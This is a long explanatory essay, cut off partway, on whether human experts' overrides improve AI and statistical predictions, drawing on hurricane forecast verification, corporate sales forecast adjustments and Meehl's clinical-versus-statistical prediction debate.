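# When experts can no longer improve on AI predictions: evidence from weather, protein structure and medicine

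## What an override is and how to tell whether it helps

In weather forecasting, medicine and a number of other fields, specialists now see an AI system's prediction before they give their own. An override occurs when the expert replaces the system's prediction or decision with a different one. Experienced people sometimes catch the system's mistakes, which is the common argument for letting them override it. In other cases, they replace good predictions with worse ones at least as often as they correct bad ones.

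Isaias, the first hurricane of the 2026 Atlantic season, is an example. Conventional computer models at first predicted that the storm would head toward southeastern Louisiana, while Google DeepMind's AI model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start, as Meszaros reported in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). On 7 October forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center moved their official track east, but it was still west of the average of DeepMind's model runs, according to EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026). Two days later Isaias came ashore near Destin, on the Panhandle, with winds of 105 miles per hour. The center's director said that the official forecast predicted the storm's strength better than DeepMind's model did.

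The forecasters compared the AI's track with other models and chose a different forecast, rather than editing the AI's track. This counts as an override because they had seen the AI's prediction before choosing their own. It is hard to tell from one storm whether that was wise, and judging a forecaster's habit of overriding takes a full year's record. Over the whole of 2025, the average of DeepMind's runs was slightly better than the official forecast at short range, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Verification 2025* (2026).

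### Four levels of accuracy

Judging an override means comparing the accuracy of up to four approaches on the same cases. The expert alone answers without seeing the AI's output. The AI alone is scored on its unedited output. The assisted expert sees that output and then gives the final answer, including any overrides. The best possible combination follows a rule that makes the best use of both the expert and the AI, for instance by accepting the expert's changes only in the kinds of case where they tend to be right.

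An expert who is less accurate than an AI can still improve its predictions. To tell whether the expert's changes help, we need to compare the AI alone with the expert assisted by the AI. People often infer the answer from how the AI compares with the expert working alone, but that comparison doesn't settle it. Suppose a radiologist is less accurate than an AI system on chest X-rays in general but has contextual information, meaning knowledge about the case that the AI lacks. For example, she may remember that the patient had part of a lung removed last year. If she changes the AI's answer only when such a fact settles the matter, her changes will make the predictions more accurate.

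Experiments have also repeatedly found the opposite pattern. In one described in the review *Man and machine* (2026), Green and Chen (2019) gave some participants an algorithm's recommendations about criminal defendants. Those participants predicted more accurately than people without the recommendations, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports a larger gap in lie detection. Participants who saw the output of a model with 90% accuracy were 76% accurate themselves, and information about the model's accuracy and confidence did not close the gap. In a situation like the first experiment's, a court or hospital that only compared its staff with and without the software would see an improvement but miss that the software alone did better.

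Laboratory participants do not represent experienced professionals well, and averages can hide skilled individuals. *Man and machine* cites research from 2025 in which some judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations.

### An invented example

Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 yes-or-no cases and gets 900 right. An expert reviews them all and overrides 60 answers, of which 25 were wrong and 35 were right. The overrides therefore correct 25 errors but introduce 35 new ones. That leaves 900 + 25 − 35 = 890 correct answers, so accuracy falls from 90% to 89%.

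With yes-or-no answers, overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right. The expert's accuracy over all 1,000 cases is irrelevant to this test. Here 25 of the 60 overrides (42%) were right, so they lowered accuracy.

The expert's overrides did harm even though the expert was much better than chance at spotting the AI's errors. The AI was wrong in 10% of all cases, so picking 60 cases at random would have found about six errors, while the expert found 25. But the AI was still right in 58% of the cases the expert picked, so keeping its answers would have been better than overriding them.

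Keeping the 25 repairs and discarding the 35 mistakes would have brought accuracy to 92.5%. Nobody can do that without knowing the answers, so 92.5% is a ceiling on what these overrides could have achieved. A workable way to combine the expert's judgment with the AI's would be less accurate. For example, an expert who doubts the AI's answer might order another test and let the answer stand until the result comes back.

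### How studies score predictions

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a predictor gets right, so a missed cancer and a false alarm lower it by the same amount. Medical studies therefore usually split it into two measures. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the predictor correctly labels as having it. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly labels as not having it.

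Positive predictive value is the share of the predictor's "yes" answers that are correct. It depends heavily on how common the condition is. A test with 80% sensitivity and 91% specificity has a positive predictive value of about 50% if one patient in ten has the condition, but only about 8% if one in a hundred does.

The invented example shows why the split matters. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 patients have the disease. In the 60 overrides, the expert finds 10 sick patients whom the AI missed, dismisses 5 whom it had found, cancels 15 of its false alarms and raises 30 new ones.

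| Invented example | AI alone | After the 60 overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients found (of 100) | 80 | 85 |
| False alarms (among 900 healthy) | 80 | 95 |
| Sensitivity | 80.0% | 85.0% |
| Specificity | 91.1% | 89.4% |
| Positive predictive value | 50.0% | 47.2% |
| Accuracy | 90.0% | 89.0% |

An override that lowers accuracy can still be worthwhile. Here, accuracy fell because the overrides caused 15 more false alarms, but five more sick patients got a diagnosis. A clinic might accept that trade if the disease is deadly and the follow-up test is cheap.

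Many systems give a score instead of a yes or no, so their sensitivity and specificity depend on the cut-off. The area under the curve, or AUC, does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. A system with a high AUC can still do badly in use if the hospital sets the cut-off too high or too low.

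For quantities such as temperature or a storm's position, the usual measure is the mean error, which is the average size of the gap between prediction and outcome, in either direction. Averaging the gaps with their plus and minus signs measures bias, a tendency to miss in one direction. All of these measures need a reference standard, which is the result treated as correct, such as a biopsy result or the storm's measured position.

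### Clinical and statistical prediction

Psychologists were arguing about human judgment and formulas long before experts had AI predictions to override. In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, about two ways of using information about a person to make a forecast. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines the clinical method as one that relies on informal human judgment, sometimes after discussion with colleagues, and the mechanical method as one that relies on a formal procedure such as an equation. Meehl argued, against some psychologists who thought the contest between the methods was artificial, that it was real and needed study. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his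 work, counts that argument among his main contributions.

Meehl had only about 20 comparisons, and they favoured the formulas. In a preface that Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he wrote that later comparisons overwhelmingly did too. He cited a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, by William Grove and colleagues (2000), which covered 136 studies from many fields. By Meehl's account, the clinician's informal method was more accurate in no more than 5% of them. Nearly half were close to ties, so the formulas usually matched or beat clinicians, but often not by a large margin.

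Most of this evidence compares the expert alone with the formula alone, so it doesn't show whether an expert who has seen the formula's answer can improve on it. Meehl himself gave the best-known reason to think an expert can. In his example, an equation gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would disregard the equation's answer. A "broken leg" has since become the standard name for a rare and decisive fact that a formula lacks.

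The broken-leg exception is sound but narrow. The fracture is certain, it will almost certainly keep the person at home that evening, and the equation doesn't account for it. A clinician's impression that a patient seems unusually motivated is weaker grounds for an override, even if it feels like the same sort of knowledge, because the impression may be wrong and its effect on the outcome is a guess. Experts who override the formula only when they have evidence as clear as a broken leg will improve on its predictions. If they find such exceptions in every fifth case, they are again relying on general judgment, which has a poor record against formulas.

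### Company sales forecasts before and after adjustment

A researcher needs the original prediction, the adjusted prediction and the outcome to find out which sort of override experts make in practice. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and their outcomes from four companies. These were a retailer and three manufacturers, one each of drugs, food and household cleaning products.

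*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), an earlier version of the study by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, describes the routine. Software first forecast the sales of each product, usually by projecting past sales forward with simple statistics. Staff from forecasting, marketing, production and sales then met to review promotion plans, weather forecasts and news of customers, and agreed on a final figure. The manufacturers' staff changed between 61% and 92% of the software's forecasts. The retailer, which had far more products to forecast each week, changed 8% in one product group and 14% in another. The software was not AI in today's sense, but the planners could override its forecasts as a doctor can override a diagnostic system.

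In three of the four companies, the changes improved accuracy on average, but only modestly. Outside the retailer, the average error, as a percentage of actual sales, fell by 3.6 percentage points, as Fildes and Goodwin reported in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007). Sorting the changes by whether they raised or lowered the forecast shows that this small net gain combined a large benefit and a large harm. The figures here are from the 2006 version.

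| Direction of change | Mean error, before → after | Median error, before → after | Changes in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 29.1% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 17.6% | 34% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 46.9% → 26.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% | 28% |
| Retailer, upward | 32.1% → 64.9% | 21.2% → 43.2% | 51% |
| Retailer, downward | 40.9% → 28.5% | 25.0% → 20.9% | 21% |

When planners lowered a forecast, they were usually right to. When they raised one, they often raised it too far, or raised it when sales turned out to be lower than the software had forecast. Fildes and Goodwin attributed this to optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encouraged. They checked whether the planners had only mistimed promotions, so that the extra sales came a month late, and found no sign of it.

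Large changes tended to improve forecasts, while small ones did little and often made them worse. Fildes and Goodwin's explanation is close to Meehl's. Planners hesitate to make a large change because a manager may ask about it afterwards, so they mostly make one when they have solid information about a coming event. Many of the small changes looked like tinkering. A consultant told the researchers that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early, then approve later ones unchanged once they feel they have done enough to justify the meeting.

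Fildes and Goodwin calculated that if the manufacturers had allowed only downward changes, the changes would have cut the average error by over 20 percentage points instead of 3.6. That figure seems to be an average over only the forecasts that planners would still have changed, since it matches the fall from 46.9% to 26.6% in the table. Averaged over every forecast they did change, the same rule would have cut the error by about 9 points. The rule was also chosen after the results were known. Even so, the planners evidently had useful knowledge and lost much of its value by making changes they should not have made.

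The retailer's upward changes scored very badly at least partly because its planners were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, rather than predicting sales. They called the result a forecast, but a sensible stock level looks like a large overestimate when it is scored against actual sales. The same problem arises whenever researchers score experts on something the experts were not trying to predict.

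The choice of measure may explain some of the rest. In *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, Davydenko and Fildes (2013) argue that many common error measures are unsuited to judging changes of this kind. Percentage errors count against upward changes because a forecast that is too low can miss by at most 100% of actual sales, while one that is too high can miss by any amount. The manufacturers' median errors improved after upward changes, which suggests that a minority of very bad ones raised the mean error. But upward changes were also more often in the wrong direction, a measure that does not depend on percentages.

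For the retailer, repeating the latest sales figure would have been more accurate on average than either the software or the planners. Some of the benefit of the planners' changes may therefore have come from correcting a weak forecast, which is easier than improving a strong one.

Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets returned to the question in *Forecast value added in demand planning* (2025), using about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Changes typically improved the forecasts for only just over half of the products. Upward changes again did worse, and large downward ones again did well. Most important for the broken-leg argument, there was only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. They seemed to respond to irrelevant or uninformative cues.

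### Relative epistemic efficiency

Besides testing whether changes helped, the 2006 version of the study tested whether facts already on record, such as recent sales and recent errors, could predict the errors in the planners' final forecasts. Among the manufacturers, these facts accounted for roughly 8% to 25% of the variation in the errors, so basic statistics could have shown in advance whether some of the forecasts would be too high or too low. However, some of the latest figures were only provisional when the planners met.

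If a given group of people cannot foresee a predictor's errors in this way, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the predictor epistemically efficient relative to them. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, defines the property relative to an observer and a domain. Within that domain, the predictor never makes a real error that the observer can systematically predict. This means that the expected difference between the outcome and the prediction, given everything the observer knows, is zero. If the system gives probabilities, the observer must be unable to pick out beforehand a set of cases in which events it rates 90% likely happen noticeably more or less often than nine times in ten.

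A predictor can be efficient and still be wrong. Yudkowsky's example is a superintelligent machine that estimates the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. The machine will not know the exact number, but we should not expect to know beforehand that its estimate will be 10% too high, because the machine could use the same reasoning we did to correct it.

Yudkowsky says the closest everyday comparison to this is the price of a heavily traded share. Prices can be wrong, sometimes badly, and then correct sharply. But people cannot reliably predict 10% corrections in the shares of large American companies a month ahead. Anyone who claims they can is met with suspicion, even from people who agree that the market makes mistakes. If a predictor is efficient relative to us, we should be at least as suspicious of our own proposals to improve on its estimates.

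Efficiency requires more than a better average score. A weather model could be more accurate than every human forecaster over a year and still run two degrees too warm in one valley on clear winter nights. A local forecaster who knew this could correct it every time, so the model would not be efficient relative to that forecaster. The same model might well be efficient relative to a newcomer, or for rainfall but not for temperature. The cases need to show whether AI systems in weather, protein structure and medicine have become efficient relative to the specialists who work with them.

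## Hurricane forecasts at the US National Hurricane Center

The National Hurricane Center issues the official US forecasts for tropical storms and hurricanes in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. After each season, it scores its forecasts and the computer models its forecasters consulted. In 2025 those models included AI models for the first time, among them one from Google DeepMind. The scores let us compare that AI alone with specialists who had seen its predictions, although the specialists also had many other models available.

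### How forecasters make the official forecast

The National Hurricane Center begins a new forecast cycle every six hours. Three hours into each cycle, it publishes a storm's expected position and highest sustained wind speed at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead (Cangialosi, Martinez et al., *Forecast Verification Report*, 2026).

Some of the most useful models take too long for this schedule. The main American global model finishes its noon run at about 4 pm, an hour after the center has published its forecast for that cycle. The center calls such models "late". So that forecasters can still use them, software takes the previous run, from 6 am, and shifts its predicted path to pass through the storm's actual position at noon. It adjusts the wind speeds in the same way. The resulting "early" model is ready in time but is based on data at least six hours old. DeepMind's forecast, labeled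 GDMI in the center's tables, is an early model of this kind.

Forecasters also look at consensus aids, which combine several models so that some of their errors cancel out. The simplest is a plain average. The HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach, or HCCA, weights each model by its past performance and tries to correct the model's usual biases. In the Atlantic from 2023 to 2025, the official track forecasts were about as good as the best consensus aids. The best individual model with a record over all three years, the European centre's physics model, was about 5% less skilful.

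The forecaster can depart from all of this guidance. For example, if satellite images or aircraft measurements from inside the storm suggest that it is stronger than in the models, or that its centre has moved, the forecaster can change the position or wind speed at any of the eight forecast times. No formula sets how much weight the forecaster gives each model.

### How DeepMind's model produces a track

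A conventional weather model solves equations for the physics of the atmosphere. DeepMind's model, WeatherNext Cyclones, instead learned from past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another. DeepMind trained it on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric records and the histories of nearly 5,000 storms, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026).

The model starts from an estimate of the current weather around the globe, on a grid with points about 28 kilometres apart. One pass through the network moves the forecast ahead by six hours. According to *WeatherNext Cyclones*, Hugging Face's technical description of the released model, the output includes temperature, wind and humidity at 13 levels of the atmosphere, and 16 further quantities that describe tropical cyclones. These include whether a cyclone exists at a given place, how strong its winds are and how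 far they extend. The model then uses its output as the starting point for the next six hours, and repeats this for up to 15 days. Joining the storm's predicted positions gives its track.

To produce a range of possible tracks, the model draws 32 random numbers for each forecast and uses them to slightly alter the settings throughout the network. Each set of numbers gives a different but physically coherent forecast. DeepMind ran ensembles of 50 forecasts in 2025 and up to 1,000 in 2026. GDMI is the ensemble's average.

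In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) trained models of this type to minimise the continuous ranked probability score. For a single quantity, such as the wind speed at one place, this score equals the average distance between the ensemble's forecasts and the outcome, minus half the average distance between pairs of forecasts. An ensemble scores badly if its forecasts are far from the outcome, and worse if they are also bunched together. The model therefore learns to spread its forecasts out when the weather is hard to predict.

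Specialised hurricane models use much finer grids than DeepMind's model, because the processes that strengthen a storm take place in its small inner core. DeepMind says scientists do not yet fully understand how its model predicts wind speeds so well without that detail. This makes it harder for forecasters to work out from physics when the model is likely to be wrong. They have to learn this from experience with the model over many storms instead, and in 2025 they had very little.

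### The 2025 results for track

The reference standard is the "best track", the center's own reconstruction of each storm's path and strength after the event. The comparison includes only cases where the center and every listed model forecast the same storm at the same time. Each table cell gives the official forecast's mean error, then GDMI's. A nautical mile is about 1.15 ordinary miles, and a knot is one nautical mile per hour.

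| Hours ahead | Atlantic track (nautical miles) | Eastern Pacific track (nautical miles) | Atlantic wind speed (knots) | Eastern Pacific wind speed (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 / 19.6 | 18.0 / 18.3 | 6.1 / 7.1 | 5.4 / 6.3 |
| 24 | 31.1 / 26.4 | 27.3 / 27.5 | 9.3 / 9.4 | 7.9 / 8.6 |
| 48 | 49.2 / 41.4 | 41.1 / 38.7 | 13.1 / 12.3 | 10.3 / 11.5 |
| 72 | 81.4 / 66.5 | 52.6 / 45.3 | 14.6 / 14.6 | 10.5 / 12.9 |
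| 96 | 113.9 / 111.7 | 77.8 / 56.7 | 17.2 / 17.3 | 14.5 / 15.9 |
| 120 | 168.5 / 173.1 | 111.9 / 87.3 | 20.4 / 21.9 | 14.2 / 16.7 |

In the Atlantic, GDMI's track error was 16% lower than the official forecast's at 48 hours and 18% lower at 72 hours. Cangialosi and colleagues call this a slight advantage, which seems too modest given that the center's five-day track forecasts have improved by about 2% a year over the long run (DeMaria, 2024, *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts*). At four days GDMI was barely more accurate than the official forecast, and at five days the official forecast was slightly better.

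The eastern Pacific had the opposite pattern. GDMI and the forecasters had about the same track error for the first day, but after that GDMI's was lower, by 27% at four days and 22% at five. Yet the forecasters' own track errors there were the lowest on record at every lead time from 24 to 120 hours, although the storms were also somewhat easier to predict than usual.

There is no obvious reason why an AI should be better than people at three days but not at five in one ocean, and at five days but not at one in the other. Chance probably explains part of the difference, since the five-day averages rest on only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific. There is stronger evidence that GDMI is generally good at forecasting storm tracks. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau and Renard, 2026) compared DeepMind's model with the European centre's physics-based ensemble and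 found that DeepMind's forecast location better for 90% of the storms evaluated in 2025. The comparison did not include human forecasters.

### Wind speed and rapid intensification

The forecasters did much better on wind speed. In the eastern Pacific they beat GDMI at every lead time, with an error 21% lower at 60 hours. In the Atlantic they were clearly ahead at 12 hours and somewhat ahead at 120. The center's final table shows a lower error for GDMI at three of the eight Atlantic lead times (36, 48 and 60 hours), by less than a knot each time, and the other three were ties or close to it. However, Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), from a Florida television station, reported that DeepMind had beaten the official Atlantic wind forecast at most lead times.

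Forecasters may have led at 12 hours in both oceans because they had more recent information. DeepMind's *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI models that start from a global weather analysis cannot directly use observations such as satellite images, and that the latest analysis is always between 6 and 12 hours old. A forecaster can see that a storm has just formed a clear eye or that dry air is disrupting it. Shifting GDMI's forecast to match the storm's current wind speed makes up for only part of this disadvantage, because it adds no information about the storm's structure.

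Rapid intensification, a rise of at least 30 knots in a storm's maximum sustained wind speed within 24 hours, is among the hardest things to forecast and the most dangerous to miss. The center measures success with the critical success index, the number of correct warnings divided by the sum of correct warnings, misses and false alarms. In 2025 the official forecasts scored higher on this index than every model available in real time, including GDMI, and caught a larger share of the events, according to *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025). GDMI scored about the same as an older physics-based hurricane model.

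There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. The index covered only storms that intensified rapidly, so it left out false alarms about storms that never did. A forecaster who predicts rapid intensification too often would score better on it than on an index that included all storms. GDMI is also at a disadvantage because it averages the ensemble's forecasts. If half the forecasts have a storm gaining 40 knots in a day and the other half have it gaining 10, the average gain is 25 knots, which does not count as a warning. When used to estimate probabilities instead, DeepMind's ensemble was the best model at predicting rapid intensification two to three days ahead, though it struggled at shorter range, according to an analysis by DeMaria reported by Local 10.

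Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, shows that forecasters can see an AI's prediction and still improve on it. According to Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center* (2026), the model gave an 80% chance of a Category 5 landfall in Jamaica five days ahead, while conventional models varied between a landfall in Jamaica and a weaker storm hitting Haiti. The center then forecast, for the first time, that a Category 1 hurricane would reach Category 5. Its wind forecasts for Melissa were more accurate than those of every model, including DeepMind's (GDMI), at nearly every lead time, and they gave almost three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall. This is only one storm, however, and both DeepMind and the center have had good reason to publicise it.

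### Weighing the 2025 comparison

The number of forecasts makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The center can score a five-day forecast only if the storm still exists five days later, so a storm that lasts ten days yields about 20 of them. The 59 five-day forecasts in the Atlantic could therefore come from as few as three such storms. Forecasts made six hours apart also tend to share their errors. If a model has the wrong winds steering a storm, it may place the storm too far north in eight forecasts in a row, which is closer to one mistake than to eight.

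The comparison also leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific, because GDMI was not available early in the season. DeepMind updated the model's storm tracker in September, which seems to have improved its later forecasts, so the season's averages may mix results from a weaker and a stronger version of the system.

Hurricane forecasters choose a track after looking at a dozen models, so there is no single model forecast to compare with their final one, as there is when someone edits a model's figure for tomorrow's temperature. This is the biggest difficulty in judging overrides. When the official track is less accurate than GDMI's, the forecaster may have seen GDMI's track and wrongly rejected it, or may have given equal weight to several weaker models.

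At every lead time from 24 to 96 hours in the Atlantic, and from 48 hours on in the eastern Pacific, the official forecast's average track error fell between HCCA's and GDMI's. At 72 hours in the Atlantic, the average error was 87.4 nautical miles for HCCA, 81.4 for the official forecast and 66.5 for GDMI. We would expect this pattern if forecasters began with the traditional consensus and moved part of the way toward the AI. The averages cannot prove that they did, since forecasters could have improved on the consensus for other reasons.

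If that is what happened, the forecasters gave GDMI less weight than its accuracy justified, which is automation neglect. It was also a sensible way to treat a new model. When DeMaria tested earlier AI models on the storms of 2023, their track forecasts were comparable to those of the best existing models, but their wind forecasts were worse than a simple projection from the storm's recent behaviour and past climate. Forecasters could not have known in June 2025 that GDMI would do so much better. By April 2026 the center and CIRA, its research partner at Colorado State University, were working to add GDMI to HCCA and the simple consensus aids (CIRA, 2026).

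In DeMaria's study, adding AI models to the consensus cut its track error by up to 11%, because different kinds of model make different mistakes. Forecasters could likewise know things that would improve GDMI's forecasts, even if their own are less accurate. Testing this would require averaging the official track with GDMI's and checking whether the result is more accurate than GDMI's alone, a comparison the center's tables do not include.

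### The 2026 season

In 2026, after a year's experience with the model, the forecasters still had not closed the gap on track. Up to 6 September, GDMI had a lower track error than the official forecast across the Atlantic, eastern Pacific and central Pacific combined. Its lead reached 30% at five days, according to figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, reported in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). GDMI only matched the official forecast on wind speed, and HCCA did best. If the center had added GDMI to HCCA by then, some of HCCA's success was due to DeepMind's model.

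Franklin, Cangialosi and Martinez helped write DeepMind's scientific paper on the model, and Cangialosi and Martinez also wrote the center's 2025 verification. Their involvement probably makes little difference to the scores, because measuring the distance between a forecast position and an observed one leaves little room for favouritism.

DeepMind's model also performed well in a prominent case, Hurricane Isaias. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, describes a preliminary analysis by HurriLab, a company founded that June by the center's former science officer Wallace Hogsett. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, and its predicted location was the most accurate. The European and American physics-based ensembles predicted landfall too far west and at least a day late. AI ensembles from the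 European centre and the US weather service were second to DeepMind's in accuracy and much better than the physics-based ensembles.

HurriLab ranked models against one another, so its analysis doesn't measure how much accuracy the center lost by keeping its track west of DeepMind's average. It does show that the two physics-based ensembles agreed with each other, and that their track errors were more than double the five-year average. A forecaster who treated that agreement as strong evidence against the AI would have been misled, because both ensembles were wrong in much the same way.

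In mid-October, GDMI's track forecasts were still more accurate than the official ones in both oceans, according to preliminary figures from Franklin that Lowry reported. The center's own verification will take longer. It published its 2025 verification at the end of March 2026.

Isaias was the only hurricane among the Atlantic's ten named storms in 2026, according to *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) from NOAA, which runs the center. The eastern Pacific had 20 named storms and ten hurricanes, according to WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026). GDMI's second winning season therefore mostly reflects its forecasts for the Pacific, where it had already done best at long range in 2025.

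Forecasters also have to keep relearning the tool, because their experience with one version's weak points may not apply to the next. By September 2026 DeepMind was running an experimental successor, WeatherNext 3. In tests on the storms of 2024, Rasp and colleagues found that it predicted track and wind speed slightly but consistently better than WeatherNext 2, a close relative of the 2025 model. But its ensemble forecasts of wind speed and storm size were more often too narrow, so forecasters who trusted their spread would be overconfident.

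### Accuracy and consistency

Defenders of the official forecast reply that forecasters aim for steadiness as well as a low average error. A model may shift its track 80 miles east in one run and 60 miles back in the next, but emergency managers deciding whether to evacuate a county cannot reverse themselves every six hours. Forecasters therefore tend to move the track gradually and wait to see whether a shift in the models lasts. Local 10 reported that the center knowingly gives up some accuracy to do this.

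Hurricane Lowell, which brushed the Hawaiian islands of Kauai and Niihau in early September 2026, is the best-documented example. In the three days before its closest approach, its path shifted markedly to the east. DeepMind's average track error for Lowell was far lower than that of the official forecast or any other model. But its predictions of Lowell's position at closest approach jumped back and forth, while the Hurricane Center's moved steadily east. Franklin judged that the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner and had been more consistent about the timing. These findings are compatible because the average covers every forecast for the storm, while Franklin was looking at the position that mattered most to Hawaii.

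If forecasters deliberately hold back, their higher error does not prove that they misjudged the AI. Scoring the official track only by its distance from the storm's actual path may be a little unfair, as it was to score the retailer's stock levels as sales forecasts.

Still, gradual adjustment can make a forecast's next change predictable. A forecast that makes full use of the latest evidence should be as likely to move one way as the other at the next update. If the center moves its track only half as far east as the evidence suggests, the next update will probably move it east again, and an attentive reader could anticipate that. Jumpy models have the opposite problem. If a large shift in one run is usually partly reversed in the next, a blend of the last two runs will tend to be more accurate than the latest run alone. Some smoothing can therefore make a forecast both steadier and more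 accurate, but beyond a certain point, more smoothing makes it steadier and less accurate.

Before GDMI, there was little sign that the center's consistency made its forecasts less accurate. For Atlantic forecasts four and five days ahead from 2023 to 2025, the official track was both more accurate and notably steadier than HCCA, according to Cangialosi and colleagues. Their comparison of steadiness left out GDMI, so the claim that forecasters are steadier than DeepMind's model rests largely on cases like Lowell. A computer can also smooth a track, so a fair comparison would smooth GDMI's track until it was as steady as the official forecast and then compare their errors. If GDMI still had the lower error, consistency would not explain why the forecasters were less accurate.

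While he was still at the center, Hogsett said in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that the official forecast was more skilful and consistent than any individual model. That fits the center's long record but not its 2025 track results, in which GDMI beat the official forecast at most lead times in both oceans. He also argued that people must evaluate new tools, make sense of conflicting information and explain the risk to the public. The verification figures don't contradict this, because a center could publish GDMI's track unchanged and still need people for all of those jobs.

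### The European centre's model and its low wind speeds

Not every AI model has been as successful as DeepMind's. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). According to Local 10, AIFS had lower track errors than the official forecast across the Atlantic and Pacific in 2025, but its wind forecasts had no skill.

AIFS nearly always predicted winds that were too weak, by almost 29 knots on average, according to its developers Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*. Its grid is about as coarse as that of DeepMind's model, too coarse to capture a hurricane's inner core. Its training made the errors worse, because a model that learns to keep its average error low, and gives only one answer, does best by predicting something between the possible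 outcomes. This flattens the peak in wind speed near a storm's centre. DeepMind avoided much of the problem by also training its model on the wind speeds that specialists had recorded for past storms.

A forecaster who knew about this bias could have improved the AI's wind forecasts by raising them. This override would have had a sound basis, since the direction and rough size of the error were known. But adding 29 knots to every forecast would have been crude. The typical error was around 70 knots for storms that intensified rapidly, so forecasts for the most dangerous hurricanes would still have been much too low.

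In August 2026 the developers published a better correction. Two machine-learning methods use the AIFS forecast for a storm and its surroundings to estimate how far off the predicted wind speed is likely to be. One, built from decision trees, uses summary figures such as the storm's predicted track and strength. The other, a neural network, uses maps of the wind, temperature and humidity around the storm. The developers trained both on storms from 2016 to 2024 and tested them on storms from 2025.

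The correction to the AIFS forecasts cut the average bias from about –29 knots to –2. It also cut the mean error by a factor of three, to around 11 knots, which was statistically indistinguishable from the error of DeepMind's model. Where a comparison with the US center's official forecasts was possible, all three performed similarly. For rapid intensification, the error fell from about 70 knots to 23, approaching that of the official forecasts. The correction used only information that was already in the AIFS forecast.

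At publication, the correction was still a prototype, and its first version covered only the single AIFS forecast, not the ensemble. In September, Local 10 was still advising readers to be wary of low wind speeds from the European AI ensemble. For the rest of the 2026 season, forecasters who used that ensemble had good reason to override its forecasts of storm strength, but much less reason to override its track forecasts.

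The center's own forecasts also have a bias of this kind, though a much smaller one. Its five-day wind forecasts in the eastern Pacific were too low by an average of 5.6 knots from 2020 to 2024, and by 5.7 knots in 2025. Adding five or six knots to each 2025 forecast, based on the earlier figures, would have removed nearly all of that year's bias. The five-day Atlantic track forecasts in 2025 were on average 120 nautical miles too far to the east-northeast. That bias had been only 11 nautical miles over the previous five years, so nobody could have used the record to correct it in advance.

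## Daily temperature and rain forecasts

Everyday forecasts are a simpler test of overrides than hurricane tracks. A computer predicts tomorrow's high in Chicago, a forecaster keeps or changes the number, and the next day a thermometer shows which was closer. The US National Weather Service has decades of such records, and they show that the benefit of forecasters' edits was shrinking well before AI weather models arrived.

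### From a physics model to a local forecast

Numerical weather prediction begins with observations from satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations. Software combines them with a recent forecast to estimate the current state of the atmosphere at every point on a three-dimensional grid. A model then applies equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate how conditions at each point will change over the next few minutes. It repeats this step until it reaches the end of the forecast period.

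A weather model's output describes grid squares many kilometres wide, so at a particular place it can be wrong in the same way day after day. A town on a valley floor, for instance, may be colder on clear nights than the square around it. Statistical post-processing corrects such errors. The main American method since the 1970s has been model output statistics, or MOS. Statisticians fit an equation linking a model's old forecasts to the weather that a station later recorded. According to slides from the National Weather Service, after each model run a computer collects the inputs, evaluates the equations, checks that the results are consistent with one another and sends them out.

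A simpler method keeps a running estimate of the model's bias at each place. The Weather Prediction Center, the national office that forecasts rain and medium-range temperatures, used this rule in 2012, according to Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014), in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*:

new bias estimate = 0.98 × old estimate + 0.02 × latest error

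Suppose the model's forecasts for the valley town have been 3.0°F too warm, and today's was 8.0°F too warm. The new estimate of the error is 0.98 × 3.0 + 0.02 × 8.0 = 3.1°F. If the model's next forecast is 70°F, the corrected forecast is 66.9°F.

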